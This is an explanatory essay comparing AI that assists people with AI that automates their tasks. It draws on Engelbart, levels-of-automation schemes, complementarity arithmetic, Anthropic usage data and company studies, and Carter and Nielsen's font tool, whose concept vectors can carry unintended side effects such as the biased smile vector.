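# AI that assists people versus AI that automates their tasks, and what concept interfaces add

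## What separates assistance from full automation, and what a concept interface is

Assistance, which much of the research literature calls augmentation, means that a person uses an AI model but still makes or shapes the decisions in a task. Full automation means that the model completes the task with no human decision between the request and the result. The value of assistance depends a good deal on what the person can see of the model's working and what they can change. One proposed way to improve assistance is a concept interface, a display or control through which a person reads, corrects or adjusts the concepts a model uses. A concept here is a property a person can name and recognise, such as "striped chest" or "formal tone", that a model represents or that its designers make it represent.

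Parking a car shows the difference between assistance and full automation. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) compares several ways to park. In an ordinary car, the driver assesses the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, the software steers, and the driver can halt the car if, for example, a group of preschool children comes along. A driverless car could drop off its owner, then find a space and park by itself. The owner decides only to send it off, and the software chooses the space and how close to get to the tree beside it. The parking assistant also does nearly all the work of moving the car, but it counts as assistance because the driver still chooses the space and can stop the manoeuvre.

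### Engelbart's proposal

The idea of building computers to assist thought began to develop in the 1950s. Engelbart (1962), at the Stanford Research Institute, gave it definite form in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office. His aim was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. He pictured an architect in front of a screen three feet across, with a computer he called the architect's "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside site from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect tries out layouts he has already thought up, moves the whole structure five feet, looks again and adjusts.

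Engelbart also divided such work into steps. In his example, writing a memorandum consists of planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. A person may do some of these steps entirely in their head, a machine may do others without intervention, and many combine the two. Engelbart added another capability, the "executive", which calls on the others in the right order at the right time. He traced it to habit, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition. In these terms, a person can hand over many steps and still be assisted if they keep the executive role, which full automation also hands to the machine.

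He counted language as a means of augmentation, along with tools, methods and training. By language he meant how a person divides the world into concepts and attaches symbols to them. He suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols affect what they go on to think. To explore this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he guessed that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept its records in a very different form and developed different ideas.

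The explicit contrast with AI came later. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) described two research traditions that had often competed for money and talent. One had people and machines work together, and the other aimed to outsource intellectual tasks completely. They proposed joining the two by giving people interfaces to the representations inside machine learning models, an idea that led to concept interfaces.

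### Automation by stages and degrees

Writers use the word "automation" in two ways. *Impacts of machine learning on work*, an analysis of information-processing tasks, uses it to mean that a system performs a task without human involvement. Engineers who study the people operating aircraft or industrial plants usually include partial automation too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the best-known scheme for partial automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They argued that the choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

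Their scheme divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) sets out the accompanying ten-level scale, which applies most directly to the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a narrowed selection at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a fixed time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether the person is told. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

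Full automation as defined above begins at about level 7, but the boundary is not sharp, because a person at level 6 who is looking elsewhere when the time runs out has not made a decision. The textbook's example is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. If it recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot is free to ignore, it is at level 4. If it takes control when the pilot fails to act, it is somewhere between levels 5 and 8, depending on how much time it allows and what it reports.

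A single task can also be automated to different levels at different stages. The parking assistant gathers and analyses the measurements and steers, while the driver makes the choices. A route planner gathers and analyses traffic reports and suggests a road, and the driver does all the driving. Both are assistance, but the person does a different part in each, so asking which decisions a person keeps is often more informative than asking whether a system is "automated".

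The ten levels don't cover what the person knows when deciding, which matters a great deal. Two systems at level 5 both wait for approval, but if one shows only a recommendation and the other also shows the basis for it, the person approving has a very different chance of noticing a mistake.

### Accepting an answer and correcting a concept

Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom from above and asks an app to identify it. If the interface shows only the answer, "field mushroom, edible", the forager has little evidence for accepting or rejecting it. A concept interface would also show the properties behind the answer: pink gills, a ring on the stem and no sac at the base. The forager turns the mushroom over and sees that the gills are white. The app had inferred the wrong colour from a photograph that showed only the cap.

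Checking means reading the concepts behind an output to decide whether to accept it. Intervention means changing a concept and having the model compute its answer again. If the forager changes the gill colour from "pink" to "white", for example, the app's new answer may well be "death cap". Steering, which suits models that write or draw, means raising or lowering a concept inside the model to change what it produces, as when someone drafting a letter to a landlord turns up the formality. Interventions usually correct a fact, such as the colour of the gills, while steering more often expresses a preference, such as how formal the letter should be, which only the writer can decide. An interface may allow only one of these operations. Some classifiers, known as concept bottleneck models, compute their answer from a list of named concepts, which makes them well suited to intervention. In other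 models, researchers have to look for the concepts after training.

Even without a concept interface, people can do more than reject an AI's answer. Herrmann distinguishes rejecting a decision from modifying it, and both from changing the data, thresholds or rules that led to it. In one example, an AI system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The plant operator can ignore the warning, or she can raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a defect, then check past cases to see whether the warnings that proved correct would still have appeared. Herrmann argues that being able to review and being able to intervene are inseparable, because noticing a fault is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Concept interfaces apply the same idea to properties that a person without technical training might recognise.

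Being able to change what an answer is based on also makes more results possible. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, distinguish interactions in which the final answer must be either the person's or the model's from those in which exchanging information can lead to a third answer. The forager may also have thought of field mushrooms at first, and may never have heard of death caps. The correct answer, which neither the forager nor the app gave at first, then comes from combining the forager's observation with the app's information about species.

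### Complementarity

Whether assistance has improved the result depends on the baseline. The strictest common standard is complementarity, which requires the person and model together to be more accurate than either alone. A weaker standard requires only that the pair be more accurate than the person alone. If the model alone would have been more accurate than the pair, there was no reason, on accuracy alone, to keep the person in the task.

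Take 100 yes-or-no cases. The person alone gets 80 right and the model alone gets 85. Both are right on 70, only the person is right on 10, only the model is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. Assume that the person sees the model's answer, keeps it when the two agree, and chooses between the two answers in the 25 cases where they disagree. If the person rightly overrides the model on 6 of its errors and wrongly overrides it on 3 of its correct answers, the team gets 70 + 6 + 12 = 88 right. This is complementarity, because the team does better than either the person or the model alone. If the wrong overrides rise to 8, the team gets 70 + 6 + 7 = 83, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone.

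The team's gain over the model is the number of the model's errors that the team corrects, minus the number of the model's correct answers that the team makes wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a general theory on this kind of count, sorting cases by whether the person's first judgement, the model's answer and the final decision were correct. They conclude that complementarity depends on the ability of either party to identify and correct the other's errors. So it helps if the person and the model make errors on different cases. If the person in the example had been right only where the model was also right, the team could not have scored above 85, however well it chose between their answers.

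*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports such a gain in an experiment on stock ordering. People working with a language model reached an average score of 0.5338, against 0.4842 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10 per cent. Both the people and the language model also had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, so even the people working without the language model had some help.

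Ferrario and colleagues criticize complementarity as a standard on several grounds. Nobody can compute it without knowing the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the model on the current patient. A person and a model that both perform poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. It also ignores the time and effort the gain requires, and a team can do better on average while doing worse for some group of people. These are good reasons to report other measures beside it, but they do not make it less useful for checking the claim that a person's involvement improved the decisions.

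### The argument for concept interfaces

The case for showing people concepts rests on four premises:

1. Assistance adds value beyond the model alone only if the person catches or redirects some of the model's errors.
2. To do that, the person has to see where the error lies.
3. Concepts show where it lies in terms the person can judge.
4. Changing a concept changes the output in the way the person expects.

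If all four hold, people should benefit more from assistance when the interface shows concepts and lets them change those concepts than when it shows only answers. Each can fail, and the cases in the following sections test them.

Premise 1 follows almost by arithmetic if value means accuracy. It is less secure if people want something else from the model, such as speed or practice at the task. The more common problem is that people don't catch the model's mistakes. In an analysis of seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a model much more accurate than its users can erode their habit of correcting it, and with it the chance of complementarity.

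People can sometimes doubt a wrong answer without seeing where the error lies (premise 2). For example, a forager standing in a beech wood who knows that field mushrooms grow in grass can distrust the answer without reading any concepts. A good confidence figure may also help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, every AI was 66 per cent accurate, but they differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often the final decisions beat those of both the person alone and the AI alone. Confidence helps people identify which answers to doubt, but it doesn't help them correct those answers.

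*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) gives evidence against taking premise 3 for granted. In the study, people received advice from AI systems about as accurate as they were, with and without explanations. All the teams achieved complementarity, but no form of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people found them persuasive in both cases. Correcting a concept is different from reading an explanation, so the result does not refute the case for concept interfaces. But concept interfaces should be compared with a confidence display, which is much easier to build. Concepts also help only people who can judge them. A forager who has never seen the sac at the base of a death cap, which is often underground, will learn little from an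 entry stating that the mushroom has no sac.

Premise 4 concerns the model more than the person. The app's answer might depend mostly on how the cap looks in the photograph and hardly at all on the entry for gill colour. If the forager then corrected "pink" to "white", the app would still answer "field mushroom, edible". The forager would have more reason to believe this wrong answer than before, because they would have fixed the only mistake they could see.

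## The same writing task in a chat window and in a coding agent

When people write a blog post or article with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, they go back and forth with it much more in some products than in others. The median conversation that produced one in the chat app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. These figures come from the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

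Suppose a librarian needs a post announcing shorter opening hours. In a chat window, she might read a first draft, ask for a less apologetic opening, notice that the post gives the wrong closing day, and then ask for a shorter version. If she sends only one prompt, she has to anticipate these problems or find them in the finished post.

Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much of the decision-making each person left to Claude, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request determines most of the answer. Websites, games and presentations score high because many different versions would satisfy the request. Claude Code had the higher average for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and its average across all conversations was 0.37 points higher. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of this gap, or roughly a quarter of a point, to people leaving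 more decisions to Claude on the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest to the different mix of things they make there.

The choice of model explains only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, handles 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations. Among sessions that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

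These differences are small for a five-point scale, and much less striking than the difference between 13 rounds and one prompt. The scale and the number of rounds measure different things. A writer can send 13 messages about punctuation and leave the whole argument of the article to Claude, or put the argument, outline and tone into one long prompt.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the interface causes the difference, because people choose which product they use. Someone who drafts an article in a programming tool may well be a software engineer who keeps notes, earlier posts and standing instructions in files the agent can read. For that person, one prompt may be enough. Separating the effects of the product and the person would take an experiment that randomly assigned writers to the chat window or the coding agent. The data also cover only Claude users, and the ratings come from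 Anthropic's classifier. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the autonomy rating in January, it reported checking its new classifiers against a human researcher on a small set of chat transcripts. It trusted them to get the direction of a difference right, but warned against treating any value as exact.

### How the Index sorts conversations

Anthropic has also classified conversations by type of interaction since the first Index report. Two of the five types count as automation and three as augmentation:

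- Directive (automation): the person gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop (automation): the person hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed, for example by asking it to edit an email and then to make it more casual.
- Learning (augmentation): the person asks for information or an explanation.
- Task iteration (augmentation): the person and Claude work on the task together, revising as they go.
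- Validation (augmentation): the person asks for feedback on their own work.

"Automation" in the Index therefore covers more than full automation. The Index counts a conversation as automated even if the person reads an edited email and decides to ask for a more casual one. The categories also differ from the autonomy rating. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

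The shares below come from the chat app and from the API, which companies' own software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic gave the chat figures in January. The API figure for August is from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025).

| Month of data | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not yet measured |
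| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |

Most of the change in chat came from directive conversations. Their share rose from 27 to 39 per cent between January and August 2025, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. Between August and November, it also changed the model that classifies the conversations, though it expects the effect to be modest.

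Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that in February 2026 augmentation rose slightly again in chat, while automation fell sharply in the API. The API figures are harder to interpret because each record is a single request and its answer, so the classifier cannot detect whether a person read the answer and asked for changes. Claude Code also splits a programming job into many small requests, and its share of the API traffic had grown, which may partly explain the fall.

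Delegation can grow overall even if its share of chat conversations stays steady, because people may take the tasks they most want to delegate elsewhere. Anthropic found that programming was moving from the chat app to more automated use through the API.

### How people describe their own use

People describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it appears in chat records. Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to interview people, because usage records don't cover what people do with Claude's output after a conversation ends. In its first study, in December 2025, 65 per cent of 1,250 professionals described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 per cent as automation. In the chat records from August 2025, the two were almost equally common.

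Similarly, in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers with 53 longer interviews, more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Both accounts could be accurate. A consultant who asks for a summary in one message and then spends an hour rewriting the summary has used Claude as an assistant, but the record contains only the request. People may also count a feedback loop as collaboration. Or they may prefer to think of themselves as in charge, which neither the records nor the interviews can rule out.

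### How companies divide the work

Companies make this choice for whole jobs as well as single tasks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles.

Of 100 internal tools that interviewees at these companies described in detail, 80 automated tasks that people had once done by hand, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Yet only two companies said AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job. Some widened roles so that one person could run a whole workflow, or moved people to tasks the models did badly. Automating a task can therefore assist the person whose job includes it. Other uses don't fit well under either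 automation or assistance, such as a dental office's AI agent that answered late-night calls that had previously gone to voicemail.

Some firms kept people in a task partly to train them. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the same study, describes law firms where junior and senior lawyers review AI first drafts together. The juniors no longer learn by writing those drafts, so the firms use the review to develop their judgement.

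Checking also used up some of the time saved. Inc. Russia reports that reviewing the output cancelled the saving in 5 per cent of the roughly 300 uses studied, and that interviewees complained most often about the volume of material to check. One company had hoped automation would let it avoid 90 per cent of its planned hiring of claims processors. Two minutes were supposed to be enough to check a claim, but staff still spent more than ten on some. Inc. Russia attributes this to fear of losing their jobs, but the anecdote is also consistent with staff thinking that two minutes was too short.

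All the companies were Anthropic customers, and the value estimates come mainly from interviews rather than financial accounts, so the figures are weak evidence of how common these arrangements are elsewhere.

### Which to aim for

The best-known economic argument for assistance is *The Turing Trap* (2022), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. Brynjolfsson accepts that automation can bring large benefits, but argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that replace people and too little into ones that extend what people can do.

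His first reason is that helping people do new things creates more value than automating what they already do. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and clothing with almost no labour, but they would still have lived far below modern standards, because most of the progress since then came from doing things nobody could do before.

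The second reason is that workers can insist on a share of the gains when a machine makes them more productive but their employer still needs them, whereas they lose bargaining power when it can replace them. People who lose economic power may also lose the political power to change course, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap. He adds that private incentives encourage automation. For instance, US law taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, and managers often find it easier to automate a step in an existing process than to invent a new process.

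*Working with AI* gives this argument mixed support. Most uses with a clear benefit raised output, but Huxiu reports that only 7 per cent directly benefited employees. The gains can go mostly to employers even when few people lose their jobs.

Other arguments for assistance concern skill and motivation. MIT economist David Autor points out in an article by the MIT Sloan business school that airline pilots should still be able to fly manually, so it matters whether relying on the autopilot erodes their skills. Harvard Business Review's *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win* (2026) predicts that automation will show gains sooner but augmentation will do better in the long run, because so much depends on how employees see and react to the strategy.

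People who delegate heavily don't report the harms these arguments predict. In the June Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions. Those who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and were about as likely as others to say they were learning more. But people are bad at noticing that they have lost a skill they no longer use, and Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessments can't rule out such losses. People who were already enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more.

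Critics of keeping a person in every task reply that it takes time and can add errors. Anthropic has seen the first problem among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People were also the main bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, makes the weaker claim that 80 per cent of delays came from waiting for people.

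A person can overrule a correct answer as well as a wrong one, as in the example of 100 cases above, and experiments with human-AI teams show that this is a real risk. But exchanges between the person and the AI can also improve the result. In the January data, Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded in 67 per cent of chat conversations and 49 per cent of API requests, and suggested that the chance to clarify and correct course might explain the difference. Chat's advantage was greater for long tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, estimated success in the API fell to 50 per cent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, while in chat it fell that far only at about 19 hours. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Claude judged its own success and people bring different tasks to chat and the API. Also, if someone breaks a long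 job into steps and abandons it when the first step fails, the data may not show a failure on a long task.

Experienced users seem to find the exchanges worth the time. In the March edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer one-off instructions than newer users, although it had earlier guessed that sophisticated users would automate more. The longer-term users were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. However, people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would make the remaining long-term users look more skilled.

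Brynjolfsson and the critics are partly answering different questions. A company can save money by removing a person from a task even if workers as a whole lose bargaining power when every company does the same. Evidence about speed and accuracy is relevant to the company's decision, but it can't show who should receive the gains.

In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, published in October 2026, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that because agents can carry out whole workflows, the question should now be how to redesign those workflows to create growth as well as cut costs. They think the choice between automation and augmentation made sense when AI helped employees with individual tasks. They expect people to increasingly supervise the agents.

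This is a reasonable objection to assigning each task separately to people or machines. Redesigning the workflow changes which decisions people make, but a supervisor still has to decide which results to accept and when to stop an agent, and needs some basis for deciding well.

### What is lost with fewer exchanges

A writer who goes through 13 rounds has 12 chances to respond to Claude's output, while one who sends a single prompt may not see anything until the article is complete. By then, a mistaken assumption may affect the whole article, and correcting it takes more than changing a sentence. If the librarian's agent has also updated the website and drafted the newsletter, the wrong closing day will appear in both of those as well as in the article.

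The number of exchanges is an unreliable measure of a writer's control. A writer who sends few prompts may edit the finished file by hand, which a count of prompts would leave out, and a good brief can settle the important decisions in advance. Even over many exchanges, people can only respond to problems they notice. According to Huxiu's account of *Working with AI*, the chief investment officer at one company discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. Someone could discuss the wording of such a forecast for 13 rounds without finding the problem, but might find it in one if the forecast came with a list of its assumptions.

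## A font design tool that turns examples into controls

Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* centres on a tool that gives a person direct control over a concept. A type designer who has sketched a new font usually wants to try bold, italic and condensed versions of it. In the tool, she chooses a starting font and makes it bolder, more slanted or narrower, and the letters on the screen change as she works.

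She can also make her own control, such as one for serifs, the small strokes that finish the ends of letters in fonts like Georgia. She drags 5 to 10 fonts without serifs into one box and 5 to 10 with serifs into another, and the tool computes from these examples how to move her font in either direction. Adjusting the serifs is steering, because their size is a matter of taste.

### From 40 numbers to a letter

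A 64-by-64-pixel image has 4,096 pixels, so describing a letter pixel by pixel takes 4,096 numbers. Numbers chosen at random would almost always look like television static. The font tool avoids this by using a generative model, a neural network that produces new items resembling its training data. James Wexler trained this one to expand 40 numbers, called latent variables, into the 4,096 pixels. Different choices of the 40 numbers give different fonts.

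The training fonts came from Erik Bernhardsson. *Analyzing 50k fonts using deep neural networks* (2016) describes how he collected 56,443 fonts from the web and converted 62 characters from each (the capitals, lower-case letters and digits) into small images. He had already trained his own network, which used 40 numbers for each font and 62 other inputs to select the character. It could draw an "A" and a "g" in matching styles by using the same 40 numbers for both.

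Wexler's model is a variational autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into latent numbers, and the decoder expands latent numbers into an image. Training adjusts both parts until the decoder's images are close to the originals. Forty numbers are too few to record every pixel separately, so the network has to use regularities, such as the two uprights of an "H" usually matching. This also lets it draw fonts that were not in the training data. Carter and Nielsen admit that the results were crude. Many of the fonts, for example, had a capital "Q" with no tail.

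### Calculating the bolding vector

None of the 40 numbers has to mean "bold" by itself. But together they are the coordinates of a point in a 40-dimensional space, and moving in some directions from that point makes the font bolder. A direction that corresponds to more or less of a concept is a concept vector. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, introduced the simple way of finding one that the font tool uses:

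> bolding vector = (mean latent vector of the bold examples) − (mean latent vector of the non-bold examples)

To change a font, the tool adds a multiple of this vector to the font's own latent vector:

> new font = starting font + amount × bolding vector

A positive amount makes the font bolder and a negative amount makes it lighter. In Wexler's model all the latent vectors must have the same length, so the tool uses a more complicated kind of addition that preserves length, but the idea is the same.

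Suppose there were two latent numbers instead of 40, and the first happened to track the thickness of the strokes and the second the size of the serifs.

| Examples | Latent vectors | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | (4, 3), (5, 3), (6, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Not bold | (1, 0), (2, 3), (3, 0) | (2, 1) |

The bolding vector is (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). The designer starts with a thin font without serifs, at (2, 0). Adding half of the vector moves the font to (3.5, 0.5), and adding the whole vector moves the font to (5, 1).

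The font has become bolder, but it has also started to gain serifs. Two of the three bold examples had serifs, compared with one of the three others. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, whether or not the designer intended it.

### What the designer gains

Professional type designers thicken some parts of a letter more than others to make it bold. In the bold version of Georgia, one stroke of the example letter barely changes, while the other becomes much thicker, and only on one side. The letters also stay roughly the same height. The obvious way to program a bolding tool is to add pixels around the edges of each letter, but this makes the letters taller.

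The font tool follows some of these rules even though nobody programmed them. Simply thickening the strokes of an "A" soon fills in the enclosed space at the top. When the tool makes the letter bolder, it also moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the space open and the letter legible. Someone who has never thought about the inside of an "A" still gets a legible bold "A".

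Choosing examples also lets people define concepts they find hard to put into words. A designer might collect ten fonts that remind her of old railway posters and ten that don't, but be unable to say what the first ten have in common. That also makes it harder to check whether the tool's concept matches hers.

The tool had less to offer professionals, since its 64-by-64 images were far from fonts that someone could sell. Rosettatype, a type foundry that welcomed the essay, thought the main challenges were working with outlines, which stay precise at any size, and finding interfaces that let designers interact meaningfully with neural networks.

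### When a label leaves something out

Bolding a letter too far gave it rough edges and made its serifs start to disappear. Carter and Nielsen expected a better generative model to reduce these faults, but they were less sure about the vector itself. Designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently, and there is no particular reason adding the same vector to both should work.

Their most important example of failure is the "smile vector" that White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, calculated from CelebA, a large collection of labelled photographs of faces. Using it to remove smiles also made the faces look more masculine, and using it to add smiles made them look more feminine.

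The cause was the same as in the invented font example. By White's figures, about 65 per cent of the smiling faces were not labelled male, compared with about 52 per cent of the unsmiling ones. Subtracting the average unsmiling face from the average smiling face therefore left some femininity in the smile vector.

White corrected this by repeating some examples until the sexes were balanced across the two groups. The same method works for the fonts above. If we count the bold font without serifs, (6, 0), and the non-bold font with serifs, (2, 3), twice each, then half of each group has serifs. The means become (5.25, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), and the bolding vector becomes (3.25, 0), which makes a font bolder without changing its serifs.

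Balancing requires someone to have noticed the side effect and to have labels for it. White also tried to sharpen images with a vector based on CelebA's "blurry" label, but the images became brighter too. He suspected that the people labelling the photographs had been more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA had no label for brightness, so he could not balance the groups. Instead, he blurred a set of photographs himself and calculated the vector from the blurred and original versions, which differed only in the blur. This method doesn't extend to smiles, because a filter can blur a photograph but can't make the person in it smile.

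What counts as a side effect can also be unclear. In CelebA, three quarters of the smiling faces had open mouths, compared with fewer than a quarter of the others. White separated these two attributes as well, so that a user could add a smile with the mouth closed. But someone who asks for a bigger smile may well expect to see teeth. The label "smile" doesn't specify whether the mouth should be open, so whether an open mouth is part of the concept depends on what that person wants.

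Not every smile vector has the same problem. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) reports that, in another face model trained on CelebA, the smile vector had no apparent correlation with most of the 12 other attribute vectors examined. This is weaker evidence than White's images because it compares the vectors rather than the faces they produced. Still, it suggests that people have to look for side effects in the particular model they are using.

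A control may therefore change features that its label doesn't cover. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the case for concept interfaces, that changing a concept changes the output in the way the person expects. A type designer can at least see unwanted serifs appear and undo the change. Carter and Nielsen suggest using the same interface to adjust the chemical properties of molecules, but a chemist who increased a molecule's solubility could not tell by looking at it whether it had also become more toxic.

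Even in the font tool, the designer sees only the side effects that show up in the letters she looks at. If she judges the bolding by an "A", she may not find out until much later what it did to the "Q". Carter and Nielsen thought that finding such biases would take careful auditing, and that it was not yet clear how to make sure an audit had found them all.

### Whether the tool changes how people think

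In the second half of the essay, Carter and Nielsen contrast two uses of computers. The first, "cognitive outsourcing", means giving a machine a problem and getting back an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. The second, "cognitive transformation", means changing the operations and representations that people think with. Words, maps and algebra have done this. Photoshop has done it on a smaller scale, since its experienced users can plan an edit in terms of layers and clone stamps, which nobody could do before such programs existed.

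They hoped that tools like theirs would do the same. The essay later describes an interface by Zhu and colleagues that lets people sketch a change to a shoe, such as a new sole, and fills in the rest using a model trained on 50,000 shoe photographs. Someone who normally thinks of shoes as "size 11, black" might learn to think about the height of the top or the shape of the heel. This is close to Engelbart's view that the symbols people can handle affect the ideas they have.

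The essay supports this claim with demonstrations and historical analogies, not a controlled study. The demonstrations show that the controls work, at least roughly, but not that anyone who used them came to think differently about fonts. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that helping people think in new ways is a "subjective and difficult-to-measure" goal. The long-term test they propose is whether creators widely use such tools and develop new styles with them.

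The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft and disagreed with much of it. In an email to the two authors, *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence*, Victor (2017) asked whether the tool, when it preserves the space inside an "A", helps its user understand the rule or only gives her a font that follows it. He argued that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves them understanding the subject better. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Alan Kay, he compared two kinds of computer to a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's effort, and a car, in which the driver's muscles wither.

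Victor's standard is stricter than the definition of assistance used here. The designer still chooses the font and how bold to make it, so the tool assists her even if she learns nothing. But his objection counts against the claim that the tool transforms thought, and the published essay partly concedes this. It describes the rule about enclosed space as "merely implicit in the model" and says it would be better if the interface showed such rules. A user who watches the crossbar fall as she increases the weight might work out the rule for herself. To test this, researchers could have one group use the font tool for a few weeks and another use a tool that only thickens the edges, then ask both groups to draw bold letters by hand.

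Experiments on music come closer to such a test. In *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020), 21 people with little or no experience of composing each wrote one piece with a conventional AI interface and one with added controls, including sliders from happy to sad and from conventional to surprising. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had learned more about composition, they averaged 4.9 with the added controls and 3.8 without. One participant used the happy-sad slider to make two contrasting passages and concluded that a piece becomes more vivid when it has both major and minor chords, which is the kind of learning Carter and Nielsen had in mind. But the participants judged their own learning after 15 minutes with each interface, and the study can't isolate the sliders' effect because they came with several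 other new tools. The "surprising" label also misled some users, who moved the slider hoping for shorter, busier notes, which it did not reliably produce.

In a second experiment, described in *Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021), 26 people composed music to match the mood of a picture, and listeners judged the pieces. With one interface, the composers chose from complete pieces generated at random, while with the other they built a piece in three parts and could ask for qualities such as a lower pitch or a slower tempo. On average, listeners thought the steered pieces matched the mood better, though the difference was modest (0.31 on a scale from −2 to 2). The composers felt much more in control when steering but did not rate the resulting pieces as significantly more expressive.

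Steering helped with fear and conflict, which rarely appeared in the model's random pieces, and made no difference for sadness or curiosity. This suggests such controls are most useful when a person wants something the model would not usually produce. But some of the benefit may have come from working in three parts, since the random interface offered only whole pieces.

### The prediction about interfaces

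Carter and Nielsen thought better methods would probably replace vectors like the bolding vector within a few years. One possibility was to train a network on regular fonts paired with their bold versions, so that it could learn a different change for each starting font. They expected the interface pattern to last, with people still adjusting high-level concepts and sometimes defining their own.

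The second part of the prediction has held up well. By 2022, according to *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), sliders were the most common control for generative models, and Photoshop had sliders for changing the happiness or gaze of a face. The music interfaces offered similar controls without using concept vectors. The first part looks less certain. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) replaced the subtraction with a classifier trained to separate faces with and without an attribute, but still added a single vector to every face. Researchers later returned to the original subtraction to steer language models.

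More sliders do not always give people more useful control. Dang and colleagues asked 138 people to reproduce a target face using between 1 and 10 sliders. The sliders had no concept names because software had selected their directions. The task became harder with more sliders. Small preview images along each slider made people's actions more goal-directed, but the researchers found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. Even with the previews, people could not always tell what a slider did.

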